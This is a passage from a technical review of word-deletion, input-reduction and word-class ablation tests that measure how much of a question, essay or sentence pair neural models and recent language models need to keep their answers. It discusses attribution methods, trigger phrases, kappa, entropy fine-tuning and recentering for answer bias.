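Mudrakarta and colleagues don't report Neural Programmer's accuracy with empty questions, so the 50% can't be corrected in the same way as the result for images. They do report which programs it chose. With an empty question, the program depends only on the table, and they call it the table's default program. For 109 of the 320 tables in their list, it was "reset, reset, max, print". For another 68, mostly tables with column names such as "rank", "gold" and "silver", it was "reset, prev, max, print".

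On average, 36.9% of the operations the network chose for real questions matched the default program for the same table. Mudrakarta and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies heavily on the table. But part of the overlap comes from the form of the programs. Nearly all the defaults end in "print", as do all programs that return a table entry, and these programs account for 69.3% of the correct answers. If the programs were compared step by step, agreement on the last of the four steps could account for about 17 of the 36.9 percentage points.

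The medal tables are clearer evidence. The network's default program for them uses "prev" to leave out the last row, which often contains totals. If the table has no totals row, this removes a country. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the network combined "prev" with "first", which picks the first remaining row. The answer was right only because the table was sorted by gold medals. When Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the network on altered versions of the validation tables, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. This shows that the network had been getting some answers from the order of the rows.

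### Deleting the common words instead

Mudrakarta and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing 56 words with little content, such as "the", "of" and "is", and keeping all the others. Neural Programmer's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.5%, and the image network's from 61.1% to 52.0%, so both kept about 85% of their accuracy. For Neural Programmer, they tested only questions it had originally answered correctly, so wrong answers that became right did not count and the deletion could not raise its score.

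They consider the table result a weakness because people often leave such words out of searches, typing "top ethnicity" instead of "what ethnicity is at the top?" The image result also helps in interpreting the retention curve, because most of the accuracy remained after deleting 56 words that included "is" and "there", two of the six highest-ranked. The word "dog" may be enough to answer a question like "Is there a dog?"

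### Edits to complete questions

Nobody would normally ask a question consisting only of "many", so Mudrakarta and colleagues also tested the networks on complete sentences. In one test, they replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently received low attribution, so "What is the man doing?" became "What is the tweet doing?" They repeated this with ten nouns, including "childhood" and "copyrights". The image network gave the same answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

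This is overstability without any missing words, but the figure probably overstates the problem. Mudrakarta and colleagues picked nouns that the network tends to ignore, and the edited questions have no right answer for it to switch to. Someone who sees a photograph of a surfer and has to say what the tweet is doing might well answer "surfing". Replacing "man" with the name of something else in the picture, such as "dog", would have been a harder test because the correct answer would have changed.

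In another test, they added phrases that do not change the question's meaning. Some of these phrases contain trigger words, while the controls do not.

| Added phrase | Image network, phrase before question | Neural Programmer, phrase before question | Neural Programmer, phrase after question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| *With trigger words* | | | |
| in not a lot of words | 35.5% | 20.6% | 10.0% |
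| in not many words | 32.5% | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| what is the answer to | 31.7% | not tested | not tested |
| if its all the same | not tested | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| one way or another | not tested | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| *Controls* | | | |
| answer this for me | 49.8% | not tested | not tested |
| tell me | 51.3% | not tested | not tested |
| answer this | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |
| please answer | not tested | 32.3% | 30.7% |
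| do you know | not tested | 31.2% | 29.5% |

Mudrakarta and colleagues also give combined scores, which count a question as correct only if the network gets it right with every phrase in the group. These are 19% for the image network and 3.3% for Neural Programmer, compared with 46.9% and 27.1% with the controls. The combined scores measure the worst case, and no single phrase lowers accuracy that much.

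Adding "in not many words" to the question lowers the image network's score by 28.6 points, while adding "answer this for me", which is also four words long, lowers it by 11.3. With "what is the answer to" in front, the network scores only 4.6 points more than it does with no question at all, even though every word of the original question is still there. This is better evidence than the retention curve that a few words can control the answer, because it shows trigger words overriding the rest of the question.

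Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to study how Jia and Liang's distractor sentences affected their third model, a reading-comprehension network. They did not draw a retention curve for it. Of 1,000 distractors, 508 fooled the network. A distractor succeeded 37% of the time if it lacked a noun or adjective that had high attribution in the question, and 60% of the time otherwise. The attributions helped predict which distractors would work, but this result doesn't show how few words the network needs.

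### The same design on questions from blind people

*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) ran similar tests on two models using VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people. One model used Kazemi and Elqursh's design but was retrained on VizWiz. The other was Pythia, which had won the 2018 VizWiz challenge.

| Model | Full questions | Empty questions | Relative accuracy when empty |
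|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and Elqursh's design | 48.8% | 38.35% | 79% |
| Pythia | 53% | 35.43% | 67% |

The same design had a relative accuracy of 44.3% with empty questions on VQA 1.0, so the floor depends heavily on the dataset. Most VizWiz questions have no answer, often because the photograph doesn't show what the person is asking about. Even with full questions, Pythia answers "unanswerable" 58% of the time. A model that gave this answer to every empty question would do quite well. Full questions add only 10.5 points for Kazemi and Elqursh's design on VizWiz, so a claim that some word is enough for half its accuracy would be uninformative.

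Halbe also added phrases to the questions. The most damaging combination, "in not many words" with "what is the answer to", lowered Pythia's accuracy to 38.16%, and 97% of its answers became "unanswerable". For a blind user, this failure is less dangerous than a confident wrong number, but it makes the system nearly useless. Pythia also usually answered "unanswerable" when Halbe replaced words in a way that changed a question's meaning. The image network did the opposite with "tweet". Pythia may have answered this way partly because "unanswerable" was often the right answer in training.

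### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

When the question format limits the possible answers, current vision-language models still show the high floor seen in 2018. The floor largely disappears when the models have to write the answer themselves. Recent tests remove the whole question or the whole image, so they measure only the floor, not how much keeping a small vocabulary would add.

Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, removed each in turn from a set of questions about Polish culture and language. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, and two open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, running only the open models both with and without extended reasoning. Without the question, the models still received the image and any multiple-choice options. The table gives the range across the six configurations.

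| Input | Multiple choice | Yes or no | Open-ended | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45.3–65.9% | 76.9–83.9% | 42.5–64.5% | 58.3–71.5% |
| No question | 39.5–56.0% | 45.4–53.1% | 0% | 30.6–35.8% |
| No image | 4.4–29.1% | 48.3–54.2% | 1.0–12.1% | 17.9–31.8% |

All six models keep 50% to 53% of their average accuracy without the question, compared with 44.3% for the 2018 network. It would be wrong to conclude that they are worse than that network, as the measure behind the "color" result would suggest. The separate columns show that, without the question, the models get none of the open-ended questions right and do about as well as a coin flip on yes-or-no questions. Those near-guesses account for roughly half of the remaining average accuracy, and multiple-choice questions account for the rest.

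The multiple-choice scores are high for a test without questions. Kołos and colleagues rotated the options and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it in every rotation, so random guessing would score 0.38%. They had also revised items that models often solved without the question. But if an image shows a castle and the options are four names of castles, the question isn't hard to guess, and a model that matches the image to the options is using real knowledge. The open-ended result also needs some caution, because a model that gets an image and no request is very unlikely to give the one answer that the scorer accepts.

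*Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that search for a document to help answer a question about an image. The task has no answer options, yet on existing benchmarks these systems did about as well with the image alone as with the image and the question, because the image always showed the main subject of the right document. Lee and colleagues then built a benchmark in which the image shows something related to that subject, and the systems did much worse. The earlier conclusion about reliance on the image therefore holds here, and the design of the existing benchmarks had hidden that reliance.

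Results without the image vary even more between benchmarks. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% accuracy without images on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Some of these questions need only general knowledge, and in others the wording or the options reveal the answer. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), by contrast, six open models lost 34 to 61 points on the basic questions without the images.

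The score a model keeps without the image may also come from repeating a single answer, like the "yes" rule of 2015. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA got 94% of 300 two-way questions right with the images. Without them it gave the negative answer every time and scored 50%, as did several other models. With part of each image blacked out, LLaVA scored 88% or 78%, depending on how much was hidden. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) likewise traces many of the scores that models kept in its tests to constant answers that happen to match common labels.

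The results also depend on how correct answers are counted. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%) were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models. One lucky guess is enough for a question to count, so this figure is a poor measure of what a single model can do. GPT-5.5, one of the five, returned an empty response to 79% of the questions without images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave a model three attempts at each of 522 tasks without the image. The model passed 67 tasks at least once, but only 4 on all three attempts.

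## Word sets chosen separately for each input

The retention curves for the image and table networks are based on one list of words for every question. In other deletion tests, the tester picks a new set of words for each input. These tests produce more striking examples, such as a question that a network still answers correctly when only "did" remains, but they support a weaker claim.

Suppose f(x) is a model's answer to an input x, and x ∩ V is what remains of x after deleting all words outside the set V. A retention curve that rises early means, roughly, that one small vocabulary serves many inputs:

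$$\text{one small set } V \text{ gives } f(x \cap V) = f(x) \text{ for most } x$$

A test that picks words separately can show only that each input contains a few words that are enough for it:

$$\text{most } x \text{ have some small set } S_x \text{ with } f(x \cap S_x) = f(x)$$

If a shared vocabulary V exists, each input x also has its own set, because the words of V that occur in x are enough for x. Separate sets don't guarantee a shared vocabulary, since they may have no words in common.

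Suppose an online shop has a classifier that forwards customers' messages to the right department. The test set contains 1,000 messages, two for each of 500 products, and the classifier relies only on the product's name. If the word is chosen separately for each message, one word is always enough. But a shared list of five names helps with only ten messages, or 1%, and covering half of the messages takes 250 names. The shared list's retention curve would barely rise above its floor over the first few dozen words.

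This classifier has learned where 500 products belong, which may be all the job requires, so it would be odd to say that it depends on a few trigger words.

### Essay scores from part of each essay

Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!*, tested programs that grade essays. They used a public dataset of human-graded essays by high school students on eight topics. Of their two networks, SkipFlow is designed to capture an essay's coherence, and MANN compares each new essay with stored graded essays. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, added a scorer built on BERT, a pretrained language model.

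Both papers measure agreement with the human graders by *quadratic weighted kappa*:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - m_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \sum_j (h_i - m_j)^2}$$

Here n is the number of essays, and h and m are the human's and the model's scores. The numerator is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same essay. The denominator is what that average would be if we paired human and model scores at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than random pairing. On full essays, the three scorers have average kappas between 0.74 and 0.78.

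A model gives every empty essay the same score, so observed disagreement equals the disagreement expected by chance, and kappa's floor in a deletion test is exactly zero. Relative kappa (kappa on stripped essays divided by kappa on full ones) therefore measures the share of above-floor performance that remains after deletion.

Parekh and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank the words of each essay separately, then added words from the top of the ranking or deleted them from the bottom. They plot results for a topic that asks for a story about patience, scored from 0 to 30, and report similar results for the other topics. SkipFlow and MANN reach 85% of their original kappa with the top-ranked 20% to 40% of the words. When the lowest-ranked quarter of the words is deleted, both keep at least 90% of their original kappa, and the BERT scorer keeps at least 95%.

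Each story has its own word set. The stories average 250 words, so 20% to 40% is 50 to 100 words.

Kappa can also stay high while the scores change. Suppose four essays deserve 10, 15, 20 and 25 points, and a model gives exactly those scores to the full texts. If it gives each stripped essay two points less, the order of the essays and the gaps between their scores stay the same. The average squared disagreement is 4 and the average for random pairings is 66.5, so kappa is still 0.94.

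Something similar happened to the real essays. This table shows how many of the stories about patience scored lower or higher than the full text.

| Words kept | Method | SkipFlow: lower | SkipFlow: higher | MANN: lower | MANN: higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Deleting | 18% | 0.3% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 80% | Adding | 9% | 80% | 3% | 31% |
| 40% | Deleting | 63% | 1% | 95% | 0% |
| 40% | Adding | 24% | 59% | 88% | 2% |
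| 20% | Deleting | 83% | 2% | 95% | 0% |
| 20% | Adding | 25% | 58% | 95% | 0.6% |

When Parekh and colleagues deleted 60% of the words, 63% of SkipFlow's scores and about 95% of MANN's fell. They report an average drop of 7% to 8% of the score range, or a little over two points out of 30. The drop among essays whose scores fell may have been somewhat larger, because the averages probably include essays whose scores didn't fall. The average for 20% deletion, for example, is only 0.3 points, less than the smallest step between whole-number scores. The deleted words clearly contributed to the scores, even if they did less to separate good essays from bad ones.

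The table also shows how much the results depend on whether words are deleted or added. With 20% of the words left, most of SkipFlow's scores were lower when those words remained after deletion and higher when they were the first ones added. Parekh and colleagues point out that attributions change with every word added or removed, so the two methods can keep different words. And if words are added in order from the most positive attribution to the most negative, a partial essay can easily score higher than the full one.

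Another drawback of keeping a fixed share of the words is that the length of the essay stays visible. Forty percent of a 400-word essay is 160 words, and forty percent of a 100-word essay is 40, so a program that only counted words would rank the stripped essays the same way it ranked the full ones. This is a realistic worry, since Parekh and colleagues cite earlier work that found length to be the main predictor of essay scores. Keeping the same number of words in every essay would remove this clue.

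### Do the essay scorers ignore word order?

Singla and colleagues conclude that the scorers behave like *bag-of-words* models, which use the words in a text but ignore their order. The deletion curves can't establish this, because the remaining words can stay in their original order and may still make sense. With 40% of its words deleted, one of their examples still begins with a sentence a teacher could grade, "In the end patience rewards better than impatience."

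Shuffling is a more direct test. Putting the sentences of each essay in random order changed scores by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for MANN and 3% for the BERT scorer, and almost half of the scores that changed went up. Shuffling all the words had similar effects. Two experienced graders who compared altered essays with the originals agreed that the shuffled ones should score lower, and often commented that they couldn't understand the altered text.

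"Bag of words" is a fair description of MANN. It fits SkipFlow less well, because SkipFlow gives almost no attribution to anything after the first 30% of an essay. Its score depends on which words come early, and shuffling changes which words those are. The BERT scorer is harder to judge because most of its attribution falls on markers that BERT adds around the text, which makes a ranking of the actual words less meaningful.

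The claim that a few words determine the score also needs qualification. Singla and colleagues replaced the 10% of words with the highest attribution, and the 10% with the lowest, with similar words. Their text reports that scores changed by 4.2% on average. Such replacements often alter the meaning, so the small change is more evidence of overstability. It also suggests that the scorers respond to broad kinds of words and that no particular word is essential.

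Recent work on essay scoring with large language models has used other tests. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) examined a scorer that their own company built on GPT-5-series models. It grades answers, averaging 54 words, about how to handle situations such as a team conflict. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. The same change had raised an older scorer's scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. So this system, at least, doesn't reward length for its own sake. It also penalized off-topic answers heavily.

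Random edits to 30% of the characters lowered the scorer's average score only to 2.98. Spelling isn't supposed to count on this test, so the small drop doesn't suggest overstability the way it would on a writing test. Walsh and Ivan did not delete or shuffle words, so their results don't show whether the scorer would accept a list of well-chosen keywords.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined the internal activity of 25 open language models with up to 10 billion parameters as they graded English tests taken by Taiwanese students. For the longer tasks, this activity predicted the human graders' overall scores fairly well. Huang and colleagues then took a response with deliberately worsened grammar and tried to raise its score by changing the activity associated with grammar. This worked barely better than changing the activity associated with vocabulary; the advantage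 was about 2% of the effect. The same held for the seven models that agreed best with human graders. These were small models without the fine-tuning that operational scorers usually get, but the result is a good reason not to infer from a high kappa that a model judges grammar itself.

### Input reduction

*Input reduction* shortens one input as far as possible without changing the model's prediction. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the importance of a word as the drop in the model's confidence when that word is missing:

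$$g(x_i \mid x) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here y is the model's original prediction, p is the probability it assigns to that prediction, and the input on the far right lacks word i. The basic algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the importance of every remaining word.
2. Remove the least important one.
3. Repeat until the next removal would change the prediction.

Removing the least important word at each step doesn't always lead to the shortest result, so Feng and colleagues use beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at once. At each step it can remove any of the five least important words, or fewer when the input is already short. They estimate importance from gradients, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network instead of a separate run for every word.

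They reduced only the questions in SQuAD and VQA and the hypotheses in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, leaving the paragraphs, images and premises complete. They then showed people 200 examples per task that the networks had originally answered correctly.

| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.6% | 31.7% |
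| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| SNLI, all labels | 1.50 | | |
| SNLI, entailment | | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76.2% | 60.6% |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores. The networks are as accurate on the reduced inputs as on the originals because the algorithm keeps the prediction unchanged, so the finding is how short the inputs become. People also saw little difference between the reduced inputs and random words from the same input. In SQuAD, for example, they preferred the reduced version 53.7% of the time.

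Feng and colleagues' image network has the same Kazemi and Elqursh design as the network behind the first retention curve, so comparing them shows how much the two claims differ. The first network kept a little over half of its accuracy when the shared vocabulary was only the word "color". Feng and colleagues' network kept all of its accuracy when the words were chosen separately for each input, with an average of 2.3 words per set.

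Part of this gap comes from the search itself. SNLI has only three labels. If a network labeled single words at random, a seven-word hypothesis would still have a 94% chance of containing at least one word that kept the original label:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^7 \approx 0.94$$

Input reduction doesn't test every word on its own, but beam search gives it many chances to find a short input that keeps the original prediction by chance. The average reduced length of 1.50 words is therefore weak evidence about how the network processes complete sentences. The SQuAD result is less likely to occur by chance, because the network has to select exactly the same span of text from a paragraph.

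One SQuAD paragraph gives the practice sites of both Super Bowl teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question asks where the Broncos practiced. The algorithm removed "Broncos" first, which made the question unanswerable, yet the network still answered Stanford University with about the same confidence. A heatmap of the full question would already reveal this fault by giving "Broncos" very little weight. In other examples, a word's importance changes sharply as the words around it are removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next.

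The surviving words aren't always nonsense. Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019), in *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, applied input reduction to BERT models that judge opinions about one aspect of a restaurant or laptop, such as the food or the fans. They always kept the words that named the aspect. In seven restaurant sentences that they chose for discussion, the words left for one model were:

- "best"
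- "fluffy"
- "watered"
- "should"
- "automatically" and "bill"
- "wonderful"
- "excellent"

No word appears twice, much as with the product names. Most are sensible signs of an opinion, and "should" comes from a complaint that the staff should be friendlier. But a surviving word can look reasonable and still be a poor reason for the answer. "Best" comes from "Certainly not the best sushi in New York", where it is negated and describes the sushi. The model was judging the place, which the reviewer did like, and the word helped it reach the right answer.

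### Overconfidence on fragments

Feng and colleagues attribute their results mainly to overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving high probability to the right answer and never includes inputs for which no answer is justified. The network has not learned to lower its confidence when a crucial word is removed, so the algorithm treats that word as unimportant and keeps removing others. In one example, the algorithm reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the network's confidence in the right answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

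One possible cause is overfitting, since networks tend to become more confident late in training. Feng and colleagues checked this by reducing inputs with copies of the SQuAD network saved from every round of training. The earlier copies gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not have solved the problem.

They then fine-tuned the networks to be unsure about reduced inputs, by maximizing

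$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first sum rewards correct answers to complete inputs. The second runs over reduced inputs and rewards high *entropy* (H), which is greatest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all answers. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Accuracy on complete inputs barely changed, but reduction now stopped earlier. The average length of reduced inputs rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words for SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 for SNLI, and from 2.30 to 2.87 for VQA. One question that had been reduced to "Did" was now reduced only to "spend Astor money on ?", and people's score on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.7% to 51.6%. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect.

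The experiment shows that the number of sufficient words can more than double while accuracy on complete questions stays the same. That number therefore depends partly on how a network responds to fragments, which rarely occur in normal use. The experiment doesn't prove that overconfidence was the original cause of the low number, because a network trained to be unsure about very short fragments will need longer ones, whatever made it confident before.

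### Which explanations survive in later models

In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) tested several explanations for these short inputs. They call the result of input reduction a *minimal prediction-preserving input*. They compared DrQA, the older SQuAD network that Feng and colleagues used, with BERT and XLNet, two pretrained language models.

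BERT and XLNet needed only slightly more words than DrQA. SQuAD questions shrank from 11.5 tokens to 2.3 with BERT and 2.7 with XLNet, compared with 2.0 with DrQA. This suggests that neither a lack of pretraining nor poor estimates of uncertainty was the cause, since other work had found pretrained models better at judging their own uncertainty. People gave exactly the right answer to 82% of the original questions, but to only 32% of BERT's reduced questions and 26% of XLNet's.

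Longpre and colleagues take this as evidence against the overconfidence account. I'm wary of that conclusion because BERT was more confident about the reduced question than about the original in 85% of cases. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions, or even on questions from a new dataset, may still be poorly calibrated on two-word fragments.

They also asked whether the surviving words were due to chance in training. They measured the overlap between two sets of words by dividing the number of words in common by the number in either set, counting repetitions. The same measure can be used to compare results from BERT and XLNet, or from models trained on different datasets.

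| What differed between the two models | Overlap of surviving words | Overlap with random words |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 57.1% | 13.8% |
| Architecture (BERT and XLNet) | 29.8% | 12.6–14.2% |
| Training dataset (BERT, average for SQuAD questions) | 35.0% | 12.8% |

The seed comparison used pairs of models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. The words kept by the two models in a pair overlapped far more than chance would produce, so the reduced questions aren't just noise. But the two models still often kept different words, so it is risky to draw strong conclusions from any single reduced question.

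Overlap between training datasets was also above the random level in 59 of the 60 comparisons, which covered BERT and XLNet on six datasets, but the margin was sometimes small. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions, the BERT models' overlap averaged 16.0%, compared with 11.6% for random words.

In the most informative test, one model received the words that another model had selected. A BERT model trained on questions about news articles scored 78.2 F1 on full SQuAD questions, 61.3 on versions that a SQuAD-trained model had reduced, and 22.8 on the same number of random words. On average across datasets, the selected words closed 46.6% of the gap between random words and full questions. Feng and colleagues had found a similar result on SNLI, where a second network gave the same label to 81.3% of the inputs reduced with the first.

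Longpre and colleagues argue that a quirk of one dataset can't explain this, and that the short inputs may contain information useful for answering questions in general. The first claim is convincing, but the second is less certain because the datasets could share quirks. All had been converted to the same format, in which every question is answered somewhere in the passage. A habit such as choosing the only date in the passage would work in many of them.

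The surviving words may also belong to a vocabulary shared across inputs. Longpre and colleagues report that 40% of the minimal inputs for SQuAD were empty, so the model gave the same answer with no question at all. Among the rest, the most common tokens were "what", the question mark, "who", "how" and "when". These are also among the most common tokens in full SQuAD questions, so their frequency alone doesn't show that they matter. A retention curve would be needed to measure how much of the model's performance remains when only these words are kept.

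Finally, Longpre and colleagues trained BERT models with a similar entropy penalty and tested them on other datasets. The average score fell by 2.7 F1 points on new datasets, by 0.2 on the original ones, and by 0.6 on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. The drop on new datasets suggests that answering from a few words is not simply a bad habit, since breaking it should then have helped. The effects varied widely between models. The SQuAD model gained 3.1 points on the distractor test, while the SearchQA model lost 4.0 points on that test and 5.9 on new datasets.

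## Removing whole word classes from the inputs of current language models

In *word-class ablation*, the tester labels every word with its part of speech, removes all words of one class, such as nouns, from every input, and runs the unchanged model on the rest. In retention curves and input reduction, by contrast, the model's own behavior determines which words stay. The most extensive deletion tests on current language models use word-class ablation.

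Removing a word class gives a single accuracy figure rather than a curve, and it does not rank individual words. "Not" and "slowly" are both adverbs, so they are removed together even if the model treats them differently. Most of the text also stays in place. In the development set of MNLI, a large English dataset for natural language inference, nouns make up about a quarter of all tokens and adverbs about 5%. Deleting the nouns therefore only shows whether the model can do without that particular quarter of the text.

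The word classes differ so much in size that their results are hard to compare directly. Deleting the nouns from MNLI lowered one BERT model's score by 13.9 percentage points, and deleting the adverbs lowered it by 11.3, although there are more than four times as many nouns as adverbs.

### The first results, from fine-tuned models

Those two figures come from Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and compared it with a larger model, RoBERTa-large, on ANLI. Annotators wrote ANLI's hypotheses over three rounds, aiming to fool a strong model. The last column below is the share above the floor, which is chance accuracy (one third for three labels).

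| Test set | Model | Intact | Without nouns | Share above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | BERT-base | 83.7% | 69.8% | 72% |
| ANLI, round 1 | RoBERTa-large | 73.8% | 43.7% | 26% |
| ANLI, round 2 | RoBERTa-large | 48.9% | 36.0% | 17% |
| ANLI, round 3 | RoBERTa-large | 44.4% | 32.4% | −8% |

In points, the loss on round 3 is smaller than the loss on MNLI, yet it takes the model slightly below chance.

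Talman and colleagues concluded that ANLI is the better dataset, because models can't do well on it using only the words left after the nouns are removed. Another possible reason for the gap is that deleting the nouns removes much more of an ANLI item than of an MNLI item. In the eight word classes they counted, nouns make up 33% of the words in MNLI, but 52% in the first two rounds of ANLI and 41% in the third.

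The remaining words sometimes still carry meaning. One stripped premise reads "To be sure, not all are", and its hypothesis reads "Every single is a". BERT correctly labeled the pair a contradiction. A person would probably guess the same, since "not all" conflicts with "every".

A year later, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, extended the test to eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. Using RoBERTa-base, they removed one of eight word classes at a time from the training data, the test data or both, giving 192 combinations of task, word class and altered data. The effect depended heavily on the task. Without nouns, accuracy on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, fell only from 94.6% to 87.3%. The review sentence "An unclassifiably awful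 study in self- and audience-abuse", for example, still contains "awful" without its nouns.

On CoLA, where the model must decide whether a sentence is grammatical, the score fell from 64.1 to 17.8 on a scale where zero is no better than guessing. We can learn little about the model from that drop, because removing the nouns from a grammatical sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, and a model that correctly rejected the stripped sentence would be marked wrong.

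Talman and colleagues also checked whether RoBERTa could be filling in the missing words. They hid one noun in sentences from a paraphrase dataset and had RoBERTa guess it. It guessed correctly 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact and 14.7% when all the other nouns were missing too. RoBERTa can therefore restore some of the lost text, which may account for part of the high scores.

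### Eight language models without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated these tests with eight large language models. Four have public weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, and OLMo 3 in two sizes. They ran the other four (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3, and Grok 4.7) through a hosting service. Each prompt asked for a one-word answer from a fixed list. For the open models, the researchers took the listed answer with the highest probability, so these models could not decline to answer.

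They altered the text in 19 ways. Fourteen of these remove or keep particular word classes, and the others shuffle the words, delete the premise, or swap the premise and the hypothesis. They ran fewer of these tests on the hosted models. Four fine-tuned encoders (BERT-type models) served as a reference, along with RoBERTa-large for ANLI.

The table gives the share of its above-floor score that each system kept. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds. The scoring column shows whether the researchers corrected for a system's preference for one answer, using a method explained below.

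| System | Scoring | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MNLI, no verbs | ANLI, no verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | Raw | 72% | 24% | 81% | 66% |
| OLMo 3 32B | Corrected | 70% | 19% | 79% | 49% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Corrected | 68% | 14% | 76% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Corrected | 63% | 29% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | Corrected | 56% | 26% | 71% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Corrected | 49% | 25% | 64% | 58% |
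| Muse Glimmer 30B | Corrected | 47% | 25% | 66% | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Raw | 36% | 23% | 50% | 47% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | Raw | 43% | 38% | 60% | 68% |

Language models not fine-tuned for the task show much the same gap between MNLI and ANLI as RoBERTa does. Model size makes little difference. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the larger one is 10 points more accurate on intact ANLI, but both keep nearly the same share of their accuracy when nouns are removed.

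Grok 4.7 is the only model in the group that reasons before answering, and its gap between MNLI and ANLI nearly vanishes. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because the result comes from one model, scored by raw accuracy on the first 400 items of each task. Their caution is justified, since with 400 items, sampling error alone could move the 43% by about a dozen points in either direction. They also write that every other system keeps at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but their figures for Mistral Large 3, the only other language model scored by raw accuracy, are 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI. Showing that reasoning removes the gap would require testing several reasoning models on complete test sets.

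### Answer bias and recentering

A model that labels meaningless sentence pairs tends to give most of them the same answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52% of the intact MNLI items and to 87% of the items with nouns removed. For Muse Glimmer, the share rose from 63% to 96%. MNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a model that gives one answer 96% of the time can score only slightly above chance, even if its probabilities still contain some information about the right labels.

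*Recentering* recovers that information. For each kind of stripped input, the tester averages the model's score for each label over all items, subtracts that average, and then picks the label with the highest result:

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_y \left( s_y(x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_y(x_j) \right)$$

Here s is the model's score for label y on input x, and n is the number of items. Suppose a model scores three stripped pairs, and its average scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 2, 6 and 2.

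| Pair | Raw scores | Raw answer | Recentered scores | Recentered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 6, 1 | neutral | 2, 0, −1 | entailment |
| 2 | 1, 7, 1 | neutral | −1, 1, −1 | neutral |
| 3 | 1, 5, 4 | neutral | −1, −1, 2 | contradiction |

The model always prefers "neutral", but it prefers it less for the first and third pairs. After recentering, the answers depend on those differences.

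The correction can be large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps 22% of its above-chance performance on MNLI without nouns by raw accuracy, but 49% after recentering. Recentering also reduces GPT-4o's loss from 28.2 points to 20.9. Mistral Large 3's 36% is therefore hard to interpret, because without its scores we can't tell how much of its loss comes from a default answer.

The same problem can affect training. In the 2022 study, a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, with the nouns removed scored 47.3% on intact test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis noticed that exactly 47.3% of the test items are labeled entailment, so the model had probably answered "entailment" every time. Their own three training runs averaged 62.9%.

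Recentering doesn't use the correct labels, but it works best when they are about equally common. If 80% of the items were neutral, subtracting the averages would remove a sensible preference for "neutral". Recentering also pools the scores of the whole test set, which a user with a single question can't do. Recentered accuracy therefore measures the information left in the model's scores, while raw accuracy measures how the model would perform in use. The two could produce considerably different retention curves, since a model that answers "neutral" to almost every fragment would have a flat raw curve until most of the words were restored.

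### Did the models memorize the benchmark?

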